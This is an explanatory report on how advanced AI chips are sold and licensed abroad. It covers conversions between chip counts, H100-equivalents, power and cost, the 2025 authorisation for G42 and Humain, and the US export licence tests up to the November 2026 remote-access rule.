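# International distribution of advanced AI chips to states and regional AI champions

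## The chips, their sellers and their buyers

The international distribution of advanced AI chips is the trade through which governments and companies outside the United States obtain the processors that train and run large AI models. American companies design most of these chips, factories in Taiwan make most of them, and US export rules determine which foreign buyers need the US government's permission. The United States and China hold ninety percent of the computing power for developing and running the most capable models, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national AI projects last updated in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Other countries that want this computing power have to buy chips, rent them remotely, or persuade an American company to build data centers there.

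### From design to data centre

An AI chip (or accelerator) carries out a very large number of simple calculations at once, the kind that make up most of the work of training or running an AI model. The most common type is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. The law determines which chips count as "advanced", and US rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), the upper category includes any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (roughly, TPP per square millimetre of silicon) of at least 5.92.

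A single chip is of little use for large models. A server maker mounts several, commonly eight, in one computer along with ordinary processors, memory and network connections. Nvidia also sells whole racks in which 72 GPUs work as one machine. A cluster is a group of servers on a network fast enough for them to share one calculation. SK Telecom, a South Korean telephone company, trained a model with 519 billion parameters in about 73 days on a cluster that began with 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips and grew to 1,536.

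Nvidia and its smaller American rival AMD design chips to sell to other companies and governments. Google (with Broadcom) and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, and either use the computing power themselves or rent it out. They make some exceptions. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates of who holds the world's AI computing power, mentions that the AI developer Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. Huawei designs the leading Chinese line, Ascend, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei sells these chips almost entirely within mainland China. A government buying chips therefore has fewer suppliers to choose from than the number of designers suggests. Nvidia alone supplies 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index.

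Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon send their chip designs to a foundry, a contract manufacturer that owns the factories and builds the circuits on silicon wafers. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* notes, for example, that the Nvidia chips Washington has cleared for sale to China are fabricated in Taiwan. A packaging plant then joins the processor to high-speed memory and tests the result. The foundry may do this itself or leave it to a specialist. The industry calls these specialists "outsourced semiconductor assembly and test" companies, or OSATs, a term also used in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce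 Department that writes and applies export rules. The finished chips go to a server maker such as Dell, HPE, Supermicro or Lenovo, and the servers go to a data centre, where the operator connects them to power, cooling and a network.

A chip on this route can cross several borders before it reaches its user. In January 2025, BIS created an exception to US rules that lets exporters send chips to private companies abroad for production or storage without a separate licence, as long as the eventual customer is not in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The exporter must keep a count of the chips entering and leaving each facility and update it at least every six months.

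### Why US law applies abroad

Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes an Nvidia chip, a second Taiwanese company builds it into a server, and a dealer sells the server to a firm in Abu Dhabi. The chip has never been in the United States, but it still falls under US export law because of the foreign direct product rule. For export purposes, the rule treats goods made abroad with certain American technology much like goods exported from the United States. *Out of Control*, a comment in the Chicago Journal of International Law, traces the rule back to 1959.

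Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024), a chip can qualify as a foreign-direct product if it is the immediate product of listed American technology or software, such as a design program. It can also qualify if it comes from a plant where an essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is itself the product of such technology. Since American companies supply design software and chipmaking machines to the whole industry, it is hard to make an advanced chip that meets neither condition.

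BIS states that an exporter whose item comes under US rules must separately determine whether the export needs a licence, based on the item, its destination, its end use and its end user. A chip going to the United Arab Emirates generally needs one.

The rule has expanded considerably. In 2020, according to Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026), BIS extended it to any firm that used American technology, software or equipment to produce chips for Huawei. The version for advanced computing chips at first covered only goods bound for China or Macau, as an earlier BIS text of § 734.9 shows, but BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) extended it to chips "destined to any location worldwide". BIS rescinded most of that 2025 rule on 19 November 2026 but kept the worldwide scope, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)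 identifies as a major development. The comment *Out of Control* argues that the further the rule extends, the more it strains both international law and American domestic law, but concedes that companies are unlikely to sue and unlikely to win if they do. Anyone arranging a supply today therefore cannot rely on this objection.

In under three years, the supply of advanced AI chips became a matter for negotiation between governments. On 7 October 2022 BIS imposed the first controls on advanced computing chips, citing national security and foreign policy (BIS, 2022). Nvidia then designed chips for China that fell just below the thresholds. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) extended the controls to those chips. To stop chips reaching China through other countries, it also required licences for exports to many more destinations, including Saudi Arabia and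 the United Arab Emirates, which gave Gulf governments a reason to negotiate with Washington. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further. It exempted 18 partner countries, capped the computing power most others could import, and presumed refusal for China, Russia and North Korea. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) described the change as one from a simple line around China and a few other countries to rules on who could import chips, how many, and where they could put them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that the rule turned chip sales into "a diplomatic tool". Several governments resented being placed in the capped group. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule. That same week President Trump toured the Gulf, and the United States announced agreements on AI data centres and chips with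 Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, replacing a general formula with country-by-country bargaining.

### Four kinds of buyer

Some foreign buyers are government agencies. GENCI, France's public supercomputing body, owns 112 AMD accelerators at a national computing centre in Montpellier. Researchers from universities and industry apply for time on them through a national scheme.

Some buyers are national AI champions, companies that a government owns, funds or favours to build the country's AI capacity. G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia are the leading examples.

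Private local firms buy chips on their own account. They include telephone companies, banks, manufacturers and "neoclouds", which are young cloud companies that specialize in AI, such as Nebius and Nscale.

The remaining kind of buyer is an American cloud company that builds a data centre in another country and fills it with its own chips. Epoch AI calls this fairly common for the hyperscalers, the few very large technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, by some definitions, Oracle) that together own most of the world's AI computing power.

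No clear line separates champions from private firms. SK Telecom bought its own H200s, but the South Korean science ministry supported the model with grants and chose the company for a national programme. US rules include a more precise test, which BIS wrote only for the manufacturing exception. Under it, a company is a "private sector end user" unless a government other than that of the United States wholly owns or otherwise controls it. SK Telecom would presumably qualify despite the grants.

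For licensing, the nationality of the company at the top matters as much as who controls it. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, explain that a buyer whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China needs a licence wherever the buyer itself is, and that this has been so since November 2023. A Singapore company with a Chinese parent is in this respect a Chinese buyer. American parentage works the other way. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule of 19 November, shipments to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, but not if the recipient belongs to a US company and the exporter files reports. (That rule has "Super Intelligence", or SI, wherever earlier ones had "artificial intelligence", in line with an executive order. The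 chips are the same.)

Any of the four kinds of buyer can take part in "sovereign AI", meaning AI projects that a government backs for national strategic reasons. CNAS counts a project only if it has an explicit tie to national strategic interests and material public investment in domestic computing, models or data. Nvidia uses the term more loosely, according to Epoch AI, and includes computing investments that a government outside the United States merely supports or facilitates. Sales under this broader definition made up around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI revenue in 2025, and companies rather than states appear to own most of the chips.

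Many "sovereign" projects also depend on American suppliers. More than three-fifths of the 185 projects in the CNAS index disclose a foreign partner, and about half of all the projects disclose an American one. The share with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31 to 37 percent since April 2026, but those projects may still run on Nvidia chips. CNAS concludes that a national data centre moves a country's dependence from American cloud companies to American hardware. That seems right, but the change still matters, because a cloud company can end a service overnight, while a chip in a national data centre keeps working even if its seller withdraws.

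### Owner, operator, customer and host

A headline that "country X received N chips" can mean that the chips are located in that country, or that a company from that country owns, operates or uses them. For example, a state-backed company from the United Arab Emirates might own 10,000 chips in a data centre in Portugal. If an American cloud company operates the site and a Japanese carmaker rents all of its capacity to train its own models, any of the four countries could be said to have received the chips. Someone judging a supply needs to know which meaning is intended. The host country can regulate the building and cut off its electricity, while the owner can sell or move the chips. The operator can see who is running what and stop it, and the customer gets the AI.

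Published figures differ in this way. Epoch AI assigns chips to the company that owns them and does not record which country they are in. It credits rented computing power to the cloud company, not the user. Epoch AI would therefore count the Portuguese chips under the Emirati company, and neither Portugal nor Japan would appear in its figures.

The law made a similar separation until recently. In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS took the view that renting out computing power over a network was not an export (the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese company that could not lawfully import a chip could therefore rent access to the same chip in a third country. The November 2026 rule restricts this for large volumes of computing.

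Real projects also divide the roles among several organizations. A government department is listed in the CNAS index as the owner of the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, which has more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The American company Oracle operates it, and G42 and its subsidiary Core42 provide the underlying infrastructure.

### Announced, authorised, delivered, installed

Chips also pass through stages of supply, and published figures often omit the stage. Chips are *announced* when a company or government has publicly promised them, and *authorised* when the exporting government has permitted the shipment. They are *delivered* once the seller has shipped them and *installed* once they are running in a data centre. Chips that need no licence skip the authorised stage.

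The number of chips usually falls between announcement and delivery. An announcement may cover a decade of planned construction. An authorisation sets a maximum, and the buyer may order less, order later or fail to find the money. The US government approved exports to G42 and Humain in November 2025, but the approvals are not evidence that any chips had arrived.

Chips counted as "delivered" may not have reached the company that will use them. Nvidia and AMD record a sale when the hardware reaches their immediate customer, which can be a server assembler. Epoch AI bases most of its estimates on these sales records, and warns that assembly takes further time and that installation can follow delivery by weeks or months. A chip "sold to" a Gulf buyer may therefore still be in a factory in Asia.

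Money totals are even less reliable. CNAS adds up announced roadmaps, signed contracts, approved budgets and actual spending because its sources do not consistently distinguish them, and it cautions against treating the sum as money already in use. Spain's 1HealthAI project is listed with a budget of $97.1 million but no number or type of accelerator. The entry for the Abu Dhabi cloud lists $3.54 billion alongside its roughly 4,000 chips. That is almost $900,000 per chip, many times the price of one, so most of the money must be for other things or for future chips.

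## Measuring the size of a chip agreement

Chip agreements may specify a number of chips, a number of gigawatts, or a sum of money, so comparing them requires converting to a common unit. The conversion takes only multiplication and division, and most mistakes come from the values used, such as a speed that a chip reaches only on certain calculations, or a price that leaves out the server.

### Chips

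Even a plain count needs checking, because sellers do not always count the same object. A Blackwell GPU, Nvidia's main product of 2025, has two pieces of silicon (dies) in one package, and most people count the package as one GPU. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), the notes to Epoch AI's sales estimates, concludes that he counted dies and that the usual count would be three million.

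Other product names cover several GPUs at once. Nvidia's specification for the GB200 "superchip" lists two GPUs and one ordinary processor (CPU). The newer GB300 puts four GPUs and two CPUs on one board, as the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood noted. A full GB300 rack, the NVL72, holds 72 GPUs according to Nvidia. The first step is therefore:

> GPUs = units announced × GPUs per unit

The multiplier for converting a seller's unit count to GPUs is 1 for a GPU, 2 for a superchip, 4 for a four-GPU board, 72 for a rack, and one half if the seller counts dies. Speed, power and price must then also be per GPU.

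### H100-equivalents

A hundred thousand old chips provide far less computing power than a hundred thousand new ones. Epoch AI therefore expresses every chip as a multiple of one Nvidia H100, according to its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic:

> H100-equivalents = GPUs × (8-bit speed of the chip ÷ 8-bit speed of an H100)

The bit length is the number of binary digits a chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, and AI developers have been moving towards them, according to Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*, a database of more than 180 accelerators. A comparison of two chips is fair only if it uses the same bit length for both.

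Nvidia's H100 datasheet lists 3,958 teraflops (trillion operations per second) at 8 bits. Nvidia explains in a footnote that this speed assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros that fall in a regular pattern, and that the speed is half as high without it. The ordinary, or "dense", speed is therefore 1,979 teraflops. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists 5,000 dense teraflops for each GPU in a GB300 rack, so one GB300 GPU is 2.53 H100-equivalents (5,000 ÷ 1,979).

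Nvidia's figure for the rack, 720 petaflops, is its speed with sparsity. Dividing it by 72 gives 10,000 teraflops per GPU, and comparing that with the H100's dense speed would double the answer. Nvidia also lists an 8-bit speed for integer arithmetic, which is only a thirtieth of the floating-point speed. You et al. use a chip's highest 8-bit speed, which for the GB300 is the floating-point one.

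H100-equivalents leave out memory, so the H200 and the H100 each count as about one, even though the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. Memory matters a good deal for running models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. For a country that mainly wants to run models, H100-equivalents probably understate what newer chips add.

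### Total processing performance

US export rules use TPP, which a reader can calculate from the same datasheets:

> TPP of one chip = dense speed in teraflops × bit length
>
> TPP of an agreement = GPUs × TPP of one chip

If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest product counts. An H100 reaches 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. A GB300 reaches 5,000 × 8 = 40,000 at 8 bits but 15,000 × 4 = 60,000 at 4 bits, so its TPP is 60,000. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, lists matching values of 15,800 for the H100 and 30,000 for a proposed chip with half the performance of Nvidia's B300. The datasheet speed needs no further doubling because manufacturers by convention already count each multiply-and-add as two operations, as BIS explained in 2023 for a neighbouring entry on its control list.

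BIS applies TPP both to single chips and to whole shipments. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of sales to China only if the chips are below 21,000 TPP and meet other conditions. A GB300 has almost three times that limit. Licence applicants add up the TPP of every chip in a shipment, according to the application instructions that CustomsMobile reproduces. BIS has also set an annual allowance in TPP. Its *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, as it stood in February 2025, let exporters send an eligible recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a separate licence. That is about 1,700 H100s, or fewer than 450 GB300s.

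Some analysts calculate H100-equivalents from TPP instead of 8-bit speed. IFP, for example, converts 3.67 million B300s into 13.9 million H100s, or 3.8 each, while Epoch AI's 8-bit method gives about 2.5 for the GB300 version. Estimates of the same GB300 shipment can therefore differ by about 50%. The gap comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 does not support. For the A100, the H100's predecessor, both methods give 0.32. The 8-bit method seems better for comparing old chips with new, because all of them can do 8-bit arithmetic.

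### Megawatts

> Power = GPUs × power per GPU

A GB300 GPU draws up to 1.4 kilowatts by itself. SemiAnalysis puts the figure at 2.12 kilowatts including the chip's share of CPUs, network cards and cooling, and this is the relevant figure for a data centre. Epoch AI's power totals exclude servers and buildings, so they understate the electricity a site needs.

A GB300 needs 2.12 kilowatts, so one megawatt runs about 470 of them, or 1,200 H100-equivalents. As a rough check, the world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). That is around 1,500 H100-equivalents per megawatt. An announcement that implies 10,000 per megawatt probably contains a mistake.

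### Dollars

> Cost of the chips = GPUs × price per GPU

Nvidia does not publish a price list for these chips. One estimate, by You and colleagues, is $38,000 to $49,000 per GB300 GPU. They added 10 to 20 percent to their range for the GB200, a method they call naive. IFP cites a reported price of about $53,000 for a single B300 card. Whole racks cost more per GPU because they include CPUs and networking. The estimates collected by You and colleagues range from $3 million per rack, according to the bank HSBC, to the $3.7–4 million that Apple reportedly paid.

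| Chip (one GPU) | TPP | H100-equivalents (8-bit) | Power of the chip alone | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 0.32 | 400 W | $10,000–15,000 (2022–23) |
| H100 | 15,800 | 1 | 700 W | $22,000–30,000 (2025) |
| B300, sold separately | 54,000 | 2.3 | 1,200 W | about $53,000 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 2.5 | 1,400 W | $38,000–49,000 |

Based on the speeds in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*, a standalone B300 is about a tenth slower than the same GPU in a GB300 rack. IFP lists the B300 at 60,000 TPP without distinguishing between the two.

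Estimating the number of chips from a budget is much less reliable than estimating the cost from the number of chips, because a budget such as the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud's may also cover land, buildings, power plants and many years of operation. The money may also rent chips rather than buy them. SemiAnalysis puts the retail price of renting a GB300 at $5.00 an hour, so a billion dollars would rent about 23,000 of them for a year.

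### The authorisation of 19 November 2025

The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and Humain had been approved to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". The limit applies to each company separately, as *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported on 19 November 2025. The Emirati ambassador to Washington welcomed the decision the same day (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*).

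Under the published conditions, both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". BIS was discussing these requirements with the companies and would monitor compliance. The department did not list the requirements, and its statement gives no delivery dates, prices or sites.

Suppose first that a "GB300" is one GPU. For each company, the maximum then comes to:

- 35,000 × 2.53 = about 88,000 H100-equivalents
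- 35,000 × 60,000 = 2.1 billion TPP
- 35,000 × 2.12 kilowatts = 74 megawatts, of which the chips alone account for 49
- 35,000 × $38,000–49,000 = $1.3–1.7 billion for the chips, or $1.5–1.9 billion for 486 complete racks

In computing power, that is nearly sixty times the cluster on which SK Telecom finished training its 519-billion-parameter model.

Strictly, though, "GB300" refers to a combination of Nvidia's Grace CPU (the "G") and B300 GPUs. Someone who knows the product line could read "35,000 GB300s" as 35,000 modules with two GPUs each, or even as 35,000 of the four-GPU boards that Lockwood described.

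| Meaning of one "GB300" | GPUs | H100-equivalents | Power | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | 35,000 | 88,000 | 74 MW | $1.3–1.7 billion |
| Module with two GPUs | 70,000 | 177,000 | 148 MW | $2.7–3.4 billion |
| Board with four GPUs | 140,000 | 354,000 | 297 MW | $5.3–6.9 billion |

"Chip" most likely means one GPU here. The department wrote "chips", and SemiAnalysis, for one, describes the GB300 rack as having 72 chips, which is its number of GPUs. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) also gave the limit as 35,000 processors. The press estimate in Business Recorder, $1 billion for 35,000 Blackwells, also suggests one GPU, because $29,000 each is already low for one GPU and would be implausible for two. This is weaker evidence, since whoever made the estimate may have assumed one GPU. Someone citing the authorisation should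 use 88,000 H100-equivalents and mention that the figure doubles if the department meant modules.

The phrase "the equivalent of" suggests that the companies may buy other models up to the same total, but the department did not publish a conversion rate between models. A GB200 GPU has the same 8-bit speed as a GB300 but only two-thirds of its TPP, so the authorisation covers 35,000 GB200s if measured by 8-bit speed and 52,500 if measured by TPP. BIS normally uses TPP, so the larger number is perhaps more likely, but this cannot be confirmed without the licences.

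### From power to chips: a 100-megawatt site

Suppose a government announces a 100-megawatt AI data centre and no chip count. To estimate the number of chips, a reader has to assume a model and a power per chip. With GB300s at 2.12 kilowatts each, including cooling:

> 100,000 kilowatts ÷ 2.12 kilowatts = about 47,000 GPUs

The site could run about 47,000 GPUs, which would fill 655 racks and provide 119,000 H100-equivalents. The GPUs would cost $1.8–2.3 billion, excluding the rest of the racks and the building. Dividing the site's power by the 1.4 kilowatts that the chip alone uses would give 71,000 GPUs, half as many again as the site could run. If the operator kept a tenth of the power for other equipment and reserve, the site could run about 42,000.

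The choice of chip model changes the number of chips more than it changes the total computing power. If the operator filled the site with H100s, and overheads stayed in the same proportion to the chip's own power, each H100 would need about 1.06 kilowatts and the site would hold 94,000. That is twice as many chips as before, with a fifth less computing power. When an announcement gives only megawatts, an estimate in H100-equivalents is therefore safer to quote than a chip count.

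### Common errors

The largest errors come from treating a campus's planned final power as its present capacity. On 15 May 2025, American and Emirati signatories agreed to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward*. At 2.12 kilowatts per chip, 5 gigawatts would run 2.4 million GB300s. The chips G42 received permission to buy six months later would use about 1.5 percent of that power.

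Another error is to treat a permitted maximum, or a buyer's plan, as a delivery. Business Recorder reported that Humain said on the day of the authorisation that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. That is seventeen times the number the United States had just allowed it. Neither number is a count of chips Saudi Arabia received that day.

Double counting is hard to spot when a buyer's plan and an export quota describe the same chips. If a buyer announces 400,000 chips over four years and the exporting government then sets a quota of 100,000 a year, adding the two figures gives 500,000, which nobody has promised. Because the quota renews each year and the plan does not, both figures have to cover the same period before they can be compared.

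Comparing agreements by chip count can rank them in the wrong order when the chips differ in generation or maker. An order for 200,000 A100s has less computing power than one for 35,000 GB300s, since one GB300 has as much as eight A100s. About 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips match one H100, according to You and colleagues. A million Trainium2s therefore have about 7.5 times the computing power of the 35,000 GB300s authorised for G42, although there are about 29 times as many chips.

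### A checklist for reading an announcement

1. What is one "chip": a die, a GPU, a module or a rack? If the text leaves this open, calculate both likely answers.
2. Which model is it? Divide its dense 8-bit speed by 1,979 to get H100-equivalents per GPU.
3. Has someone announced the chips, authorised them, delivered them or installed them?
4. What period does the number cover, and does it include chips from an earlier announcement?
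5. If the figure is in megawatts, is that power available now or when the last building is finished? Divide by the power per chip with cooling.
6. If the figure is in dollars, does it pay for chips, racks, a whole site or rented time?
7. Do the figures agree with one another? For GB300s, one megawatt goes with about 470 chips and roughly $20 million in chip purchases. If an announcement is far from this, its chips, power and money probably belong to different dates or different parts of the project.

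## Finding out whether a shipment needs a US licence

TPP also helps to determine whether BIS has to approve a shipment. An exporter, or a buyer who wants to know what its supplier will face, can work through five questions:

1. Is the chip covered?
2. Which country is it going to?
3. Where does the buyer's ultimate parent company have its headquarters?
4. Who will use the chip?
5. Is the recipient exempt?

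The destination country, the buyer's parent company or the user is enough on its own to require a licence. For example, a chip that could otherwise go to France without a licence needs one if a Chinese company owns the French buyer. The same questions apply after delivery, since US rules also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country.

### The chip

BIS gives each type of controlled good an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). AI chips come under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. The letter "a" after the number marks the upper category, which includes every chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. An H100 has more than three times that TPP, and a GB300 more than twelve times. The letter "b" marks weaker chips that BIS still controls, and "z" marks products that contain a controlled chip but that BIS lists mainly for another reason,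 such as encryption. Buyers of less familiar hardware can ask the seller for the ECCN.

### The country

Five Country Groups matter for AI chips. A country can be in several at once, and China is in all three of the D groups.

| Group | Why a country is in it | Long-standing members | Does the destination alone require a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A:5 | Close partner of the US in export control | France, Germany, Japan, South Korea | No |
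| A:6 | Partner with narrower privileges | Israel, Singapore, Taiwan | No, except for Singapore since November 2026 |
| D:1 | National security concern | Kazakhstan, Laos | Yes |
| D:4 | Concern about missile technology | Qatar, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | Yes |
| D:5 | US arms embargo | China, Iran, North Korea | Yes |

BIS sometimes moves countries between groups. A country's group for a given shipment is the one listed in Supplement No. 1 to Part 740 of the Export Administration Regulations on the day of the shipment.

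The 2023 rule required a licence for shipments to countries in the D groups, unless they were also in A:5 or A:6. Israel was exempt because it is in both D:4 and A:6. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule restores the earlier requirements for D:1, D:4 and D:5. An exporter with a customer in Israel should check whether the restored text still has the exception.

Many countries are in none of the five groups. Shipping a chip to one of them does not require a licence on the basis of destination unless BIS has named the country specifically, as it has now done for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

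### The parent company

The rule on buyers with a Chinese ultimate parent also applies if the parent has its headquarters in Macau or any other D:5 country. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the D:5 list has more than 20 countries, including Cuba, Libya and Sudan. The rule therefore treats a trading company in Kenya with a Sudanese parent the same way as a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the requirement covers both the "a" and "b" chips and the "z" products that contain them.

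A licence can be granted, but refusal is likely for shipments to Chinese-owned firms outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept a presumption of refusal for these firms when it relaxed its review of some sales to China in January 2026.

### The user

BIS keeps an Entity List of companies and organisations that it considers a risk, and a shipment to any of them, in any country, generally needs a licence. In October 2023, BIS added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. Foundries making chips to these companies' designs then needed a licence to send them the finished chips.

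Subsidiaries that are not on the list are harder to judge. A rule of 30 September 2025 extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed entities, but BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Unless BIS has extended the suspension, the rule is in force again, and an exporter has to check who owns the buyer as well as whether the buyer is listed.

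Since November 2026 the exporter also has to think about the buyer's own customers. A data centre that rents a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies needs a licence even if no Chinese company owns any part of it.

### The exemptions

Some recipients may not need a separate licence. Companies with a US parent can receive chips in the five named countries, subject to reporting. Private manufacturers can receive chips for production or storage under the exception described earlier, which BIS kept in November 2026.

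In October 2024 BIS extended its "validated end user" scheme to data centres. A foreign company that passes BIS's review can receive chips under one general authorisation instead of many separate licences, and its host government must assure the United States that the technology will be "safe and secure" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The AI Diffusion Rule later split the scheme in two. According to JD Supra, companies from the partner countries could apply for "universal" status, which was valid in most of the world, and companies from other countries, except Macau and the D:5 group, could apply for "national" status. BIS has since rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule. The 2024 scheme predates that rule, so it could survive the rescission, but an exporter should confirm this with BIS before relying on it.

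### From the Diffusion Rule to the guidance of May 2026

The current test is easier to understand with its recent history, because for a year and a half BIS's practice differed from the printed regulations.

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world and then relaxed this by tier. The 18 partner countries were in the top tier, and Macau and the D:5 countries were in the bottom one. Every other country was in the middle tier, with a national cap of 790 million TPP for the three years from 2025 to 2027. That is:

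> 790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 49,900 H100s

The cap is equivalent to about 13,200 GB300s. Purchases by data centre operators with validated status did not count towards it. Even so, the cap was tight by later standards. Ten months later, the United States authorised 35,000 GB300s for G42, with more than two and a half times the TPP that the cap allowed.

The tiers did not follow the existing Country Groups. For example, the rule put Poland and Switzerland in the capped tier, although both are in Country Group A:5. It also introduced a control on the weights of certain AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the changes and until 15 January 2026 for the rest, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*.

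In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements, but it left their text in the regulations. This unexpectedly put the parent-company test in doubt. BIS had created the test in November 2023 as a separate control on certain buyers, and the Diffusion Rule then moved the part covering the most powerful chips into its new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, exporters could reasonably ask whether it had also stopped enforcing the test for those chips. If it had, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could buy Blackwell chips without a licence.

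BIS replied a year later with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, which stated that the test still applied. BIS reasoned that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule had not affected it. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) describes the guidance as a response to confusion in the industry.

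Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) suggests that an "18-month enforcement gap" before the guidance may have let Chinese firms buy Blackwell chips without licences, but also mentions a Bloomberg report that Trump administration officials disputed whether there was a gap. Eighteen months is too long if the gap began with the decision of May 2025, which came only about a year before the guidance. BIS's position is formally sound, since nothing it announced in 2025 expressly dropped the 2023 test, but an exporter who read the regulations in good faith could have concluded otherwise. BIS seems to have allowed for this, because it told "bona fide" data centre operators that the guidance did not require them to stop using chips they already had, "until further notice".

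### The rule of 19 November 2026

The guidance covered Chinese-owned buyers but not Chinese customers who rented access to chips. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported in August 2026 that the administration was drafting a rule on renting. BIS released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect when it was published three days later. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The scandal can explain at most the rule's timing, because the August report indicates that drafting had begun months earlier.

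The 132-page document is an interim final rule, so it binds companies before the public has commented on it. Johnson reports that the Commerce Department cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to justify skipping the usual notice. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change the details. Gonzalez (2026), in *New BIS rule targets AI chips flowing to China through third countries*, still called it the new rule on 3 December. Morrison Foerster mentions a separate 30-day allowance for some shipments already on their way.

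**The five countries.** BIS says it requires a licence for Malaysia and the other four countries because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". None of the five has been in a D group, and Singapore is covered despite being in A:6. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warns that it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion. It may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Governments in the region that want chips therefore have a reason to police their own dealers.

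The exclusion for American companies covers firms whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. It depends on the filing of reports, and accounts differ on who must file them. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, writes that the American companies must file every month. Morrison Foerster writes that whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must file. The law firm's version is more precise and fits how US rules usually work. Either way, a supply contract should name the party that files, since the shipment could lose its exclusion if a report is missed.

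**Data centres with Chinese customers.** The control on renting applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with a parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Johnson's report mistakenly describes this as a restriction on data centres in the embargoed countries, but it depends on where the customers have their headquarters.

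In chips, the threshold is:

> 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 H100s
>
> 12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 GB300s

The H100s would fill about 95 eight-chip servers. The GB300s would fit into three racks and need less than half a megawatt. SK Telecom's training cluster was about twice the threshold at its final size. Under the limit, a Chinese company could rent a few dozen servers to run a product, but not enough to train a large model quickly.

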